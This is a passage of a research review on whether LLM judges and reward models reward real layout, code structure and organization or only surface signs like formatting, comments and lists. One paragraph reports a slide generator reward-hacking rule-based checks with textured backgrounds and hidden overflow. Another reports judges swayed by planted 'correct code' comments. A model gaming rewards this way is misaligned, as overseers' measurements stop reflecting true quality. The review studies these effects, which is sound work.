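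Each model saw both versions in random order. It had to pick the damaged one, name the kinds of fault and mark where they were. The researchers scored the picks by averaging the success rates for the two orders, to avoid rewarding position bias. They scored the naming of faults by subtracting the false alarm rate from the correct detection rate, the same idea as $S + R - 1$.

The best of 12 models completed the whole chain correctly in 24.7% of cases. This is much harder than choosing the better layout, because the model had to name exactly the right kinds of fault and mark every damaged region and no others. A marked region counted only if its overlap with the true one was at least half of the area the two covered together. A model could pick the damaged page every time and still fail most chains. Ranking and training use only that pick, so the 24.7% figure is little evidence of how these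 models would do as reward models. It is more relevant to an LLM judge whose comments another model uses to fix the page.

Deng and colleagues also asked each model to repair the damaged page using its own diagnosis. Models that diagnosed a case correctly were generally more likely to repair it, but they often got only one of the two tasks right, and some repairs succeeded after a wrong diagnosis. A model may therefore have usable information about a fault that it can't name or locate.

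### Do ratings fall as slides get worse?

A pointwise judge should lower its rating of a slide in step with the damage done to it. Kang, Bao and Goswami (2025) tested this on 234 presentation slides in *VLM-SlideEval*. They damaged each slide in ten steps of increasing severity, changing its geometry (the position of its elements), its style or its text. The text edits could drop or add whole boxes, so only the geometry and style edits held the content fixed. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and versions of GPT-5.

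On a 5-point scale, ratings stayed the same or fell in 87–95% of steps for geometry and 88–98% for style. On a 100-point scale, these figures dropped to 62–73% for geometry and 63–81% for style. The 100-point scale didn't noticeably improve the correlation between ratings and severity either, so Kang and colleagues recommend the 5-point scale for layout.

But a judge that always gave the same rating would get 100% on this measure, because an unchanged rating counts as a success. Coarse scales produce more unchanged ratings, which probably explains part of the difference. For the text edits, the measure was a misleadingly high 100% with 5-point ratings, while GPT-5's correlation with severity was only about 0.5. That correlation rose to about 0.75 on the 100-point scale.

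Two models' ratings of the same damaged slides often had a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 for geometry and style, but for text the highest correlation between any pair was 0.55. The models evidently respond to similar features of a layout, though they could be making the same mistake.

The same study gave the models whole presentations with the slides shuffled and asked for the original order. The correlation between their order and the original (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was between 0.04 and 0.12. Some presentations surely have more than one good order, and restoring an order is harder than noticing a bad one. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the fairly consistent ratings for geometry and style, and it suggests that a model could judge single slides well without being able to judge how a presentation develops.

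### When a worse layout also loses text

The reward model in *Seeing is Improving* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the highest reported accuracy of any layout judge, picking the better of two layouts 97.4% of the time. It scores posters and similar designs, where the task is to place given text on a background image. However, the pairs are easier than DocReward's, and their content isn't fully fixed.

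The researchers made four versions of every design. Level I is the original. Level II is the output of a language model trained on 200,000 layouts. For level III, they moved the elements of that output by random amounts. For level IV, they moved them much further, changed font sizes and deleted some text and images. They used every combination of two levels as a training pair, which gives six pairs per design.

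| Level | Text accuracy | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| II | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| III | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| IV | 0.53 | −1.35 |

Text accuracy measures how well software can read the required words from the finished image. It falls sharply at level III, where only positions are damaged, because elements end up off the canvas or on top of one another. Whether this counts as a layout fault or a content fault depends partly on how the terms are defined. The judge receives the required text as an input, so it could get most of these pairs right just by checking for missing words.

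Only Levels I and II keep nearly all their text. If the six pairings of levels appear equally often in the test, the reward model must judge at least 84% of the pairs from these two levels correctly to reach its overall score, even if it is perfect on the other five pairings. The model therefore doesn't depend on missing text alone. As with DocReward, though, the better version in these pairs is always the original and the other is always made by a machine.

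Guo and colleagues used this reward, together with rewards for text accuracy, to train a model that looks at its own layouts and revises them. On their own test set, GPT-4o gave the model's layouts an average score of 8.59 out of 10, compared with 8.31 for Claude 3.7's. On two outside test sets, Claude 3.7 scored slightly higher (8.42 to 8.36 and 8.79 to 8.61). The trained model's advantage over a strong general model may therefore be limited to the kind of design the reward model learned from.

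Earlier work controlled content even less. In *Leveraging Human Revisions for Improving Text-to-Layout Models*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had four designers correct machine-made layouts for phone screens, then trained a reward model to predict how far a layout was from its corrected version. The designers could add and remove elements, and the average number per screen rose from 11 to 13. A low reward could therefore mean either that a screen was badly arranged or that something was missing.

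### Rules instead of a judge

Some layout faults need no learned judge, because a program can measure them. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, wrote rules for four faults in slides. The program displays the slide in a browser and then checks the following:

- whether its proportions are close to 16:9;
- how much of its area is blank, meaning that brightness hardly varies there;
- whether elements overlap or stick out of their containers;
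- how far the centre of its visual weight is from the centre of the slide.

Six annotators with experience in slide design marked these faults in a set of slides, and the researchers compared the rules with three models. The table gives the probability that a slide with the fault gets a worse score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Fault | Rule | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
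| Wrong proportions | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Too much blank space | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Colliding elements | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Visual imbalance | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

GPT-5.2 accepted the proportions of nearly every slide, even almost square ones, although its prompt stated the criterion. Its ratings of overall slide quality had a correlation of 0.22 with human ratings. The slides in this study differ in content, so disagreement about content could partly explain the low correlation, but it can't explain the errors about proportions.

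Pan and colleagues then trained a slide generator, GLM-4.7-Flash, with different rewards. Human ratings of its slides rose from 3.31 to 3.56 when the reward came from the rules, but only to 3.35 when it came from GPT-5-mini looking at the slides. Ties partly explain the smaller gain. The training method learns from differences in score among eight attempts at the same slide, and in about 30% of cases GPT-5-mini gave all eight the same score, which left nothing to learn from. The rules did so in 0.14% of cases. A judge can therefore give roughly accurate ratings and still produce too many ties to be useful for training.

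The paper also reports signs of reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better, but the evidence is weak. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave an average of 4.75 to the generator trained on its scores and 4.73 to one trained on a simpler version of the rules, although people preferred the second generator's slides. The generator trained on the full version of the rules scored higher than both, at 4.77.

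There is clearer evidence that the generator exploited the rules. It added textured backgrounds so that blank areas no longer counted as blank, and it used page settings to hide overflowing content and get the proportions right. The researchers could see what it was doing and changed the measurements to block both tricks, which is harder to do with a judge whose reasons are unknown. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach. It averages five measurable rewards, including one for fonts, and cites their low cost, stability and ease of auditing.

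Rules like these cover only the faults someone has written down, so a design can score well on all of them and still be poor. When Pan and colleagues removed the penalty that kept the generator close to its original behaviour, 95% of slides had the right proportions, excess blank space almost vanished, and collisions and imbalance fell further than they had with the penalty. But the generator also stopped producing most of its earlier designs and instead filled in a few safe templates.

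## Can judges tell well-structured code from badly structured code that does the same thing?

Code allows a stricter check on content than prose does, because it can be run. If two versions pass the same tests, they do the same thing on the tested inputs, even if they differ in how they divide the work into functions, nest loops or repeat code. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), tests showed that 5 of the 65 model-written refactorings with conclusive results broke something that had worked before.

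Most studies of code judges either change only a program's surface features or change its structure without checking that its behaviour stayed the same.

### One long function or three short ones

Here is an invented function that adds up a bill, applies a discount code and charges for delivery on small orders.

```python
def bill(items, code):
    total = 0
    for price, quantity in items:
        total += price * quantity
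    if code == "SAVE10":
        total = total * 0.9
    if total < 50:
        total = total + 5
    return total
```

The next version divides the same calculation into three functions.

```python
def subtotal(items):
    total = 0
    for price, quantity in items:
        total += price * quantity
    return total

def discounted(total, code):
    if code == "SAVE10":
        total = total * 0.9
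    return total

def bill(items, code):
    total = discounted(subtotal(items), code)
    if total < 50:
        total = total + 5
    return total
```

Both versions do the same arithmetic in the same order, so they give the same total. They differ in structure because the second puts the discount rule in its own function, which a programmer can test, change or reuse separately. But the second version also has two new names that describe what each step is for, and 14 lines of code instead of 9. In real refactorings, the comments often change too.

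Adding the comments "subtotal" and "discount" to the long function would give both versions the same descriptive words, but not the same number of functions. A stricter test would compare two versions with three functions each, one of which divides the work in the wrong places. In that version, the first function could add up the items and check the discount code, the second could apply the discount and check whether delivery is due, and the third could add the charge. A judge that counts functions would find no difference between the versions, but a programmer who wanted to change the discount would have to edit two functions instead of one.

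Passing the same tests isn't quite enough to make a fair pair. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) sorts functionally compatible programs into three groups:

- "equivalent" programs differ only cosmetically, for instance in comments or local variable names;
- "style" pairs do the same operations in a different form, so a standard mechanical refactoring could turn one into the other;
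- "algorithm" pairs do different operations, for instance because one program stores earlier results and the other recalculates them.

The two bills are a "style" pair. In an "algorithm" pair, one program may be faster or use less memory, so a judge could have good reason to prefer it regardless of organization.

### Edits that shouldn't change the verdict

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LLM judges keep the same verdict when only the surface of a program changes. The researchers took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem, and removed all comments. A judge read the problem and one solution, reasoned step by step, and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers then made six kinds of edit that don't change the program's behaviour.

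The table gives the percentage of Python solutions that two of the six judges called correct.

| Edit | GPT-4o, correct solutions | GPT-4o, incorrect solutions | Gemini 2.0 Flash, correct solutions | Gemini 2.0 Flash, incorrect solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 79.7 | 36.5 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 88.1 | 48.2 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6 | 39.2 | 81.3 | 39.8 |
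| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6 | 29.0 | 76.0 | 32.2 |
| Comments that misdescribe the program | 60.5 | 17.5 | 68.8 | 23.5 |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3 | 44.6 | 84.3 | 48.2 |
| One unused function added | 77.7 | 32.8 | 81.6 | 43.2 |

These are all control edits, so the study measures invariance ($S$) and not sensitivity ($R$). It gives only an upper limit on $S$, because verdicts that changed in opposite directions cancel out in the acceptance rate. After the misleading comments were added, GPT-4o accepted 24 percentage points fewer of the correct solutions, so at least 24% of its verdicts on them changed and $S$ was at most 0.76.

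Four of the edits only add comments. The other two change the code in ways relevant to refactoring, which usually introduces new names and functions. Random variable names generally made the judges more lenient. In a follow-up with Gemini on Python, one-letter names made it stricter, but longer names made it more lenient, and this effect grew with length. A person would probably find a program full of random 24-letter names harder to follow.

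Of the six edits, adding an unused function is the closest to a change of structure. Adding one had no consistent effect across judges, but when Moon and colleagues added eight to each Python program, Gemini accepted 53% of the incorrect solutions instead of 36.5%. This lengthened the programs from about 350 characters to 1,950, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity. The judges were assessing correctness, so they should have ignored the unused functions, whereas a judge of organization should mark a program down for them.

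The researchers also had Gemini write test cases before judging. This cut the average effect of the edits on incorrect solutions from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may be less affected by the edits.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only the notes around the code. A note describing one candidate as a refined revision shifted verdicts towards that candidate, so a test that compares refactorings shouldn't tell the judge which version was refactored.

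### What reward models make of readability

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) presents the broadest test of reward models for code. Its benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Each pair tests one of five criteria: functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability. The researchers measured how often each of more than 50 reward models gave the better program the higher score.

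Of the 1,499 readability pairs, 1,371 come from commits (saved changes) on GitHub, and the version after the commit counts as the better one. The researchers found candidate commits by searching for terms such as "split function", "dead code", "pep8" (a Python style guide) and "test coverage". Several language models then had to agree that a change had one clear purpose, and a model wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer. The other 128 pairs are maintainability fixes that the code analyser CodeQL had verified.

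These pairs don't hold behaviour fixed. The commits all came from changes that a project had accepted and not reversed, but the paper doesn't describe running both versions on the same tests. Paul and colleagues remark that non-functional improvements often accompany functional changes. The criterion is also much wider than structure, since it includes names, formatting, comments and documentation. A reward model could score well without being able to judge how a program is divided up.

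The table compares accuracy on readability with accuracy on correctness, in percent. The middle column covers only the correctness pairs that also come from commits.

| Reward model | Correctness, all pairs | Correctness, commits only | Readability and maintainability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene 70B | 87.7 | 79.9 | 75.5 |
| Nemotron 70B | 88.8 | 75.8 | 65.8 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 87.3 | 77.5 | 75.1 |
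| CodeScaler 8B | 87.4 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| Themis 8B | 91.8 | 89.3 | 86.1 |
| Themis 32B | 94.3 | 93.2 | 87.6 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are weak on everything except correctness. For readability, the gap depends heavily on which correctness pairs are used for comparison. Athene scores 12 points lower on readability than on correctness overall, but only 4 points lower than on correctness pairs from commits. For Skywork, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 2. Most of the correctness pairs come from programming contests and standard exercises, and existing models do very well on some of these. Athene, for example, got 98.9% on a set with bugs planted by hand. The models seem to do worse on real commits in general, though Nemotron has a clear weakness on readability.

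Some reward models that write their rating as text scored far below 50%. One with 14 billion parameters got 25% on readability. Paul and colleagues attribute the low scores to the coarseness of such ratings. That explanation is consistent with the ties in the tests of document layout.

### What training on each criterion gained

The researchers trained the Themis reward models in the table themselves, first on about 110,000 general preference pairs and then on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. Unlike an ordinary reward model, a Themis model takes an instruction that names the criterion. The researchers retrained or reconfigured the 8-billion-parameter version in several ways to find out what had helped.

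| Version of Themis 8B | Accuracy on readability and maintainability |
| --- | --- |
| Full training, with the criterion named when scoring | 86.1% |
| Full training, with all criteria listed when scoring | 82.5% |
| Trained without naming any criterion | 82.1% |
| Trained on readability pairs only | 71.1% |
| Trained on correctness pairs only | 62.3% |

Naming the criterion raised the score by about 4 points. Training on readability pairs alone helped surprisingly little, and the resulting model scored below Skywork, which is the same size. Paul and colleagues take this as evidence that training on one criterion helps with the others, but the readability-only model was also trained on far fewer pairs.

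That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained only on speed, memory, security or correctness each reached between 83% and 90% on their own criterion. Readability may be harder to learn because it covers many kinds of change, from renaming a variable to splitting a class. Its labels may also be less reliable, because no test can confirm that a program became more readable the way a timer can confirm that it became faster.

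The full model's 11-point lead over Skywork probably overstates its advantage too, because the same procedure selected both the training and test commits. Themis could have learned what that procedure tends to accept, even though the training commits are older and come from different projects. Even the smallest Themis model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Athene on readability, by 78.8% to 75.5%. That would be odd if the test mainly measured a general understanding of programs.

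### Refactorings that all passed their tests

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, came much closer to a controlled comparison. Their system rewrites a group of programs so that they share a library of common functions. It generates several candidate rewrites, discards any that pass fewer tests than the original, and keeps the one with the lowest value of

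$$-\log p(L) - \sum_n \log p(\rho_n \mid L),$$

where $L$ is the new library, $\rho_n$ is the $n$-th rewritten program, and $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the code. This is the total surprisal, the same quantity that let GPT-2 pick out shuffled articles. It's low when the code is short and follows familiar patterns, and when the library makes the programs easy to predict.

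To check this measure against human opinion, the researchers collected 19 problems, each with two refactorings that had passed every test. Four people chose the better one without knowing the scores. Their instructions come close to a definition of judging structure. They were told to consider whether the functions would be reusable in other programs, whether they combine well and whether each has a clear job, and to disregard comments and trivial differences in naming. They were also told that a version isn't better just because its main programs are short.

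Surprisal matched the human choices best, and token count (tokens are the units of text a language model reads) came reasonably close. A language model's probabilities may therefore carry some information about good structure, even without a prompt to judge it.

The study is too small to establish this, since random choices would agree with the majority on 13 or more of the 19 problems about 8% of the time. All four judges also helped write the paper. The pairs included the refactorings with the highest and lowest surprisal, which gave surprisal an advantage over the other measures. The study compared people with automatic measures, so it provides no evidence about how a prompted LLM judge or a trained reward model would have chosen.

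### Programmers disagree about modular code

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the closest test of how judges compare modular code with undivided code. For 706 of the pairs, the researchers took Python snippets that weren't divided into functions or modules and had CodeGemma 7B, a small code model, write a modular version of each. They reviewed the results by hand, which is weaker evidence of equal behaviour than running tests. About 2,200 other pairs differed in comments, readability or computational complexity.

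Three of 73 experienced programmers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first version) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). On the modularity pairs, two programmers' ratings differed by 1.81 points on average. If people chose among the six ratings at random, the expected difference would be

$$\frac{6^2-1}{3 \times 6} = 1.94.$$

The programmers therefore agreed barely more often than chance would predict, if their ratings were spread fairly evenly over the scale. Their disagreement is understandable, because many programmers would keep the nine-line billing code as it is. They can read it at a glance, while the three-function version makes them jump between functions.

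Five models then rated the same pairs, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the three programmers' average. On modularity, the average distance ranged from 1.05 points for Qwen3-Coder 30B to 1.95 for DeepSeek-GRM 16B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.46 and GPT-5 mini at 1.79. A model can get a low average distance through cautious ratings as much as through good judgement. If the human ratings were evenly spread, a model that answered 2 every time would be off by only about 0.9 on average. GPT-5 mini gave each rating about as often as the programmers did, but still often disagreed with them about individual pairs.

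The prompt for these ratings also identified the modular version, so the models could state a preference without having to recognize modular code. In a separate experiment that did depend on recognition, a model first chose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two snippets that matched them. Across all four kinds of pair, the two choices agreed only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash.

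If a model couldn't tell the snippets apart, its choices should match its stated preference about half the time, so these models seem to have told them apart and usually picked the opposite of what they said they preferred. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone can favour modular code in general and still find it excessive for a ten-line exercise. Position bias also makes the result harder to interpret. When the researchers swapped the two options, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its choice only 35% of the time, and GPT-5 mini 63%. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a judge's own description of its standards.

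### Metrics disagree as well

Software engineers have automatic measures of code quality that could replace human opinion as the reference. But most measure only one property, and the result can depend on how it is calculated. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the independent paths through a program, which for simple code is the number of branches and loops plus one for each function. The long bill has a complexity of 4 and the three short functions have 2 each, so the split version looks better by the average per function, which falls from 4 to 2, but worse by the total, which rises from 4 to 6.

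An average per function also improves when a program is split in the wrong places. So does the modularity score that Mokhova and colleagues used to describe their pairs, which is the number of functions and modules divided by the number of lines. Both measures can show that a program has been split, but not whether it was split well.

Established measures also give conflicting results on real code. *SWE-CI* (2026) compared language models' code with human code on tasks that the models had solved. The models did well on Pylint, which checks code against style conventions, but worse than people on the maintainability index, a formula that combines size, branching and vocabulary. Whether a reference favoured the models' programs or the human ones would therefore depend on which measure it used.

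Many tools look for code smells, which are patterns such as overlong functions or duplicated code that suggest a design problem. The refactoring system in *REFINE* (2026) removed many smells, but the paper warns against treating this as a general improvement in quality. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* found that fewer smells in one place can accompany problems elsewhere in the project, for instance in code that calls the changed function. A judge that sees only one file could miss those problems.

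Evidence from a current model is also inconclusive. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rated code produced with various techniques for improving code quality. One technique, a loop built around a code analyser, reduced maintainability warnings by up to 18 per thousand lines. But Claude gave its code lower scores than code from a technique that ranks candidate programs, for all four models that wrote the code. Human ratings of the two techniques differed by less than 0.2 points, within the margin of error. Claude's scores may reflect a difference that the human raters missed, or one that doesn't matter to them.

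Using a person's refactoring as the reference has a different problem, because other refactorings can also be valid. *CodeTaste* (2026) points this out about its own test, which uses 100 large refactorings from open-source projects. In one part, coding agents decided for themselves what to change, and their choices were far from the human ones. Pairing code with a model's rewrite is also unreliable, because the rewrite may be no better than its source. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) found that models asked to make well-structured code more readable still removed comments and renamed things.

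Rewarding only correctness avoids the need for an agreed standard of structure, but it treats all solutions that pass the tests as equal, even when some are more maintainable. *PreMaQ* (2026) found that correct solutions to the same task differed substantially on two maintainability indicators, and that larger models didn't reliably write the more maintainable code.

### How to build a matched test

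People agree more easily that a program has become worse than that it has become better. *SmellBench* (2026) starts from clean, human-written code in seven real projects and adds one of seven kinds of code smell, which gives 294 cases where the worse version is known. The benchmark tests whether coding agents can repair the damage, but the same cases could test whether a judge notices it. Researchers would need to run both versions on the same tests, and preferably on many generated inputs, to confirm that they behave the same.

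A test would also have to hide who wrote each version, so that a judge couldn't score well just by recognizing human code, as DocReward may have done with documents. One way is to have the same model rewrite both versions, with instructions to keep the structure in one and damage it in the other, and then format both automatically.

As in the proposed essay test, the judge would answer separate questions about correctness and structure, and damaging the structure should change only the answer about structure. Renaming variables sensibly, or dividing the code in a different way that programmers consider equally good, should change neither answer. Some pairs should also have the same number of functions in both versions, as in the badly divided bill.

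Several programmers would need to judge each pair, and the test should keep only the pairs where they clearly agree on which version is better structured. Mokhova and colleagues' results suggest that this would eliminate many short snippets. Larger programs would probably be kept more often, because a discount rule copied into six files makes far more work for a programmer than one in the middle of a nine-line function.

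## Do judges reward organization or only its visible signs?

A judge of code can count functions instead of assessing how well the code is organized. A judge of prose can likewise count lists, headings and signposts such as "there are two reasons for this".

To test whether judges reward only the visible signs of organization, researchers have to change those signs, keep the content the same and ask people which version they prefer. Judges clearly favor formatting in such tests. It is harder to say how much of this preference is a mistake, because the human answers conflict.

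### Lists against prose

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features that judges might overvalue: length, jargon, flattery, vagueness and structure (meaning lists). For structure, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be "more structured" with nothing else changed, and then rewrote the result to undo the change. Like Reber and colleagues, they compared the two rewrites and left out the original.

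The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing lists should be. This is probably a copying error, since two versions with the same lists would be unlikely to produce such lopsided results, but we don't know what instruction was actually used.

Four open reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time on average. Three paid annotators also compared each pair, and their majority preferred the list version about as often. Reward models agreed with people more closely on lists than on the other four features. The study's three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed from people most on length and vagueness.

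Reward models' agreement with people doesn't show that the models can tell when a list helps. On individual pairs, the models disagreed with the human majority 12.6% of the time. A judge that always chose the list would have disagreed about 10% of the time, because people chose the list in about 90% of pairs.

The annotators also agreed with each other less than the 90% figure might suggest. Based on their reported agreement rate, all three made the same choice in only about 42% of the pairs with a clear majority. Majority voting makes a preference look stronger. If each person picks the list 75% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three will pick it 84% of the time.

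### From a mild preference to a near-constant one

The sample of preference data in which the response with a list won 65.5% of the time came from these reward models' training set. The models' 89.5% looks like a large amplification of that preference, but some of the increase comes from the way the study counts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of

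$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} = 0.64.$$

A reward model that learned exactly this rate would add 0.64 points for a list, so if two answers were otherwise equal, the one with the list would always score higher. The 89.5% therefore measures how consistently the models favour lists, but not how strongly. The strength also matters in RLHF, because better content easily outweighs a small bonus for lists.

A reward model can also learn a consistent preference from very little data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding false labels to a clean set of preference pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response in bold type was falsely labeled better than the identical response without it, and in 1.4% a response formatted as a list was falsely labeled better than the same content without the list. A standard reward model trained on this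 mixture preferred bold versions 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Even a few of these pairs have a large effect because their content is identical.

### Retraining against lists

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to weaken these preferences. They picked training pairs in which neither response contained a list and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response as one. They kept the plain response labeled as the preferred one. They trained the reward models further on 750 of these pairs and 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

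| Change after retraining | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the models preferred the list | −10.0 points | −20.2 to +0.2 |
| How often they disagreed with people about lists | +4.7 points | −5.4 to +14.9 |

After retraining, the models chose lists less often, but their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The intervals for both changes include zero, so neither change is certain. A rise in disagreement would make sense, though, because the models had preferred lists as often as people did before retraining made them choose lists less often than people did. The same method worked much better for vagueness, where the models had started far from human opinion and disagreement fell by about 23 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

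In all the new pairs, the list loses to a response that people had already preferred for its content. A model trained on these pairs can learn to score lists lower, but it can't learn to tell useful lists from useless ones, because the pairs contain no examples of a list that helps.

### When is a preference for formatting a mistake?

Formatting often helps readers, so a judge that favours it may simply be right. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, argue that anyone who wants judges to agree with people should correct them relative to human preferences. Their model makes the distinction precise. Let $Z^h$ be the underlying score that people give a response, $Z^l$ the judge's score, and $X$ a set of measured features such as the number of headings. Then

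$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^{\top} X,$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ holds one weight per feature. If people like headings, $Z^h$ already includes that. The weight on headings differs from zero only if the judge likes them more or less than people do. Removing a preference that people share makes the judge worse by this standard, and the retraining against lists may have done just that.

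Psychologists have found that the benefit of headings depends on the text and the reader. For *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text*, Lorch and Lorch had students read texts with or without headings, overviews and summaries. These signals made no difference to recall when the topics had a simple structure, but when the structure was complex, they affected what students remembered and in what order. Lorch and Lorch also found, in *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, that headings helped people recall unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones. A judge that gave every heading the same bonus would therefore be wrong about some texts, even if the bonus were right on average.

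Ordinary users seem to have a modest preference for formatting. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users choose between two anonymous answers. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers.

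| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

An 11% rise in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%. The figure for lists in the last column isn't statistically significant. Bold type, lists and length tend to occur together, so the separate estimates are uncertain. An answer with more headings may also have better content. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the site's ranking for all these features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. The adjusted ranking didn't match outside tests of ability any better, so voters who seemed to favor formatting may partly have been responding to quality.

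*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) makes a closer comparison, testing LLM judges on 50 questions. Each question had the same answer in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. Every judge saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. For 30 of the pairs, two people also chose the version they would rather read and use.

| Who chose | Preferred the Markdown version |
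| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Two people, average | 57% |

Soumik concludes that every judge except GPT-4o is biased. That is plausible, but the human figure is weak evidence because it comes from two people, one of them Soumik, who made the same choice on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Even so, a judge that picks Markdown almost every time has a consistent preference that these readers didn't share.

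The judges' preference for Markdown varied by topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time for mathematics and factual questions, but had no overall preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o favoured prose. These results are rough because each topic had only ten questions, but the pattern is sensible, since headings are more useful in an explanation than in a story. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the preference without removing it. For Claude, the share of Markdown choices minus the share of prose choices fell from 0.68 to 0.49.

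The two human baselines differ widely, at about 90% for lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study and 57% for Markdown in Soumik's. Majority voting can't explain the gap, because it would raise 57% only to about 60%. Differences in the questions may explain part of it, since a fifth of Soumik's were creative writing tasks, and differences in what the rewrites changed may also contribute. Until a larger group of people rates both kinds of pair, whether a judge passes could depend on the choice of baseline.

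### Explicit analysis and expert readers

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, compared AI judges with experts on a different kind of structure. The study had language models analyse collections totalling 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One system produced its analysis from a single prompt, while the other used predefined operations, such as looking for unstated assumptions, noting what the documents left out and challenging its own conclusions.

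Claude Opus 4.6 scored the step-by-step system between 15.6% and 32.0% higher than the single-prompt one, depending on the domain. Judges based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also favoured it, by somewhat smaller margins. When given no scoring criteria, judges from two model families chose its output in 96.2% of comparisons. Four experts compared the analyses without knowing which system had produced which, and they disagreed. Two preferred the single-prompt analysis because it was more concrete and factually disciplined, one preferred the step-by-step analysis for its depth of inference, and one saw no meaningful difference.

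The paper concludes that AI judges reward making structure explicit, while experts want to learn something new. Surfacing assumptions was the strongest dimension for the AI judges, but the experts who preferred the single-prompt analysis thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

But the two systems produced different content, so the 96.2% doesn't measure a preference for form. Stating an assumption that a surgeon finds obvious still adds a claim, and it might help a reader from outside the field, much as headings help with unfamiliar topics. Four experts are also too few to show what experts in general prefer. A matched study would show the experts and the judges the same findings in two forms, labelled steps and continuous prose.

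### Blank lines, spaces and indentation

Extra blank lines and spaces make good control edits because, unlike lists and headings, they give the reader almost no information about the text. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a software tool that makes such edits and checks whether a judge's verdict still matches the expected one. They tested it on four LLM judges.

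On school essays graded from 1 to 6, they measured the average gap between each judge's grade and the expected grade. They also gave the judges repeated copies of unedited essays to show how large the error is without any edit. The columns are correct only if the paper numbers its three layout tests in the order it describes them.

| Judge | Unedited copies | Blank lines | Extra spaces | Indentation |
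| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Only the blank lines stand out, increasing the error by 0.8 points for Claude and 0.9 for Gemini, both large on a six-point scale, and by 0.3 for GPT-4o. With extra spaces, three judges did better than on the unedited copies and none did worse, a sign that the figures are noisy. Each test used only ten essays, so a 3-point error on one essay moves the average by 0.3.

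The tool also ran on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, whose verdicts are usually yes or no. The next table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected verdict, averaged over the four judges.

| Task | Unedited copies | Blank lines | Extra spaces | Indentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays | 37.5 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 40.0 |
| HarmBench | 68.2 | 61.7 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
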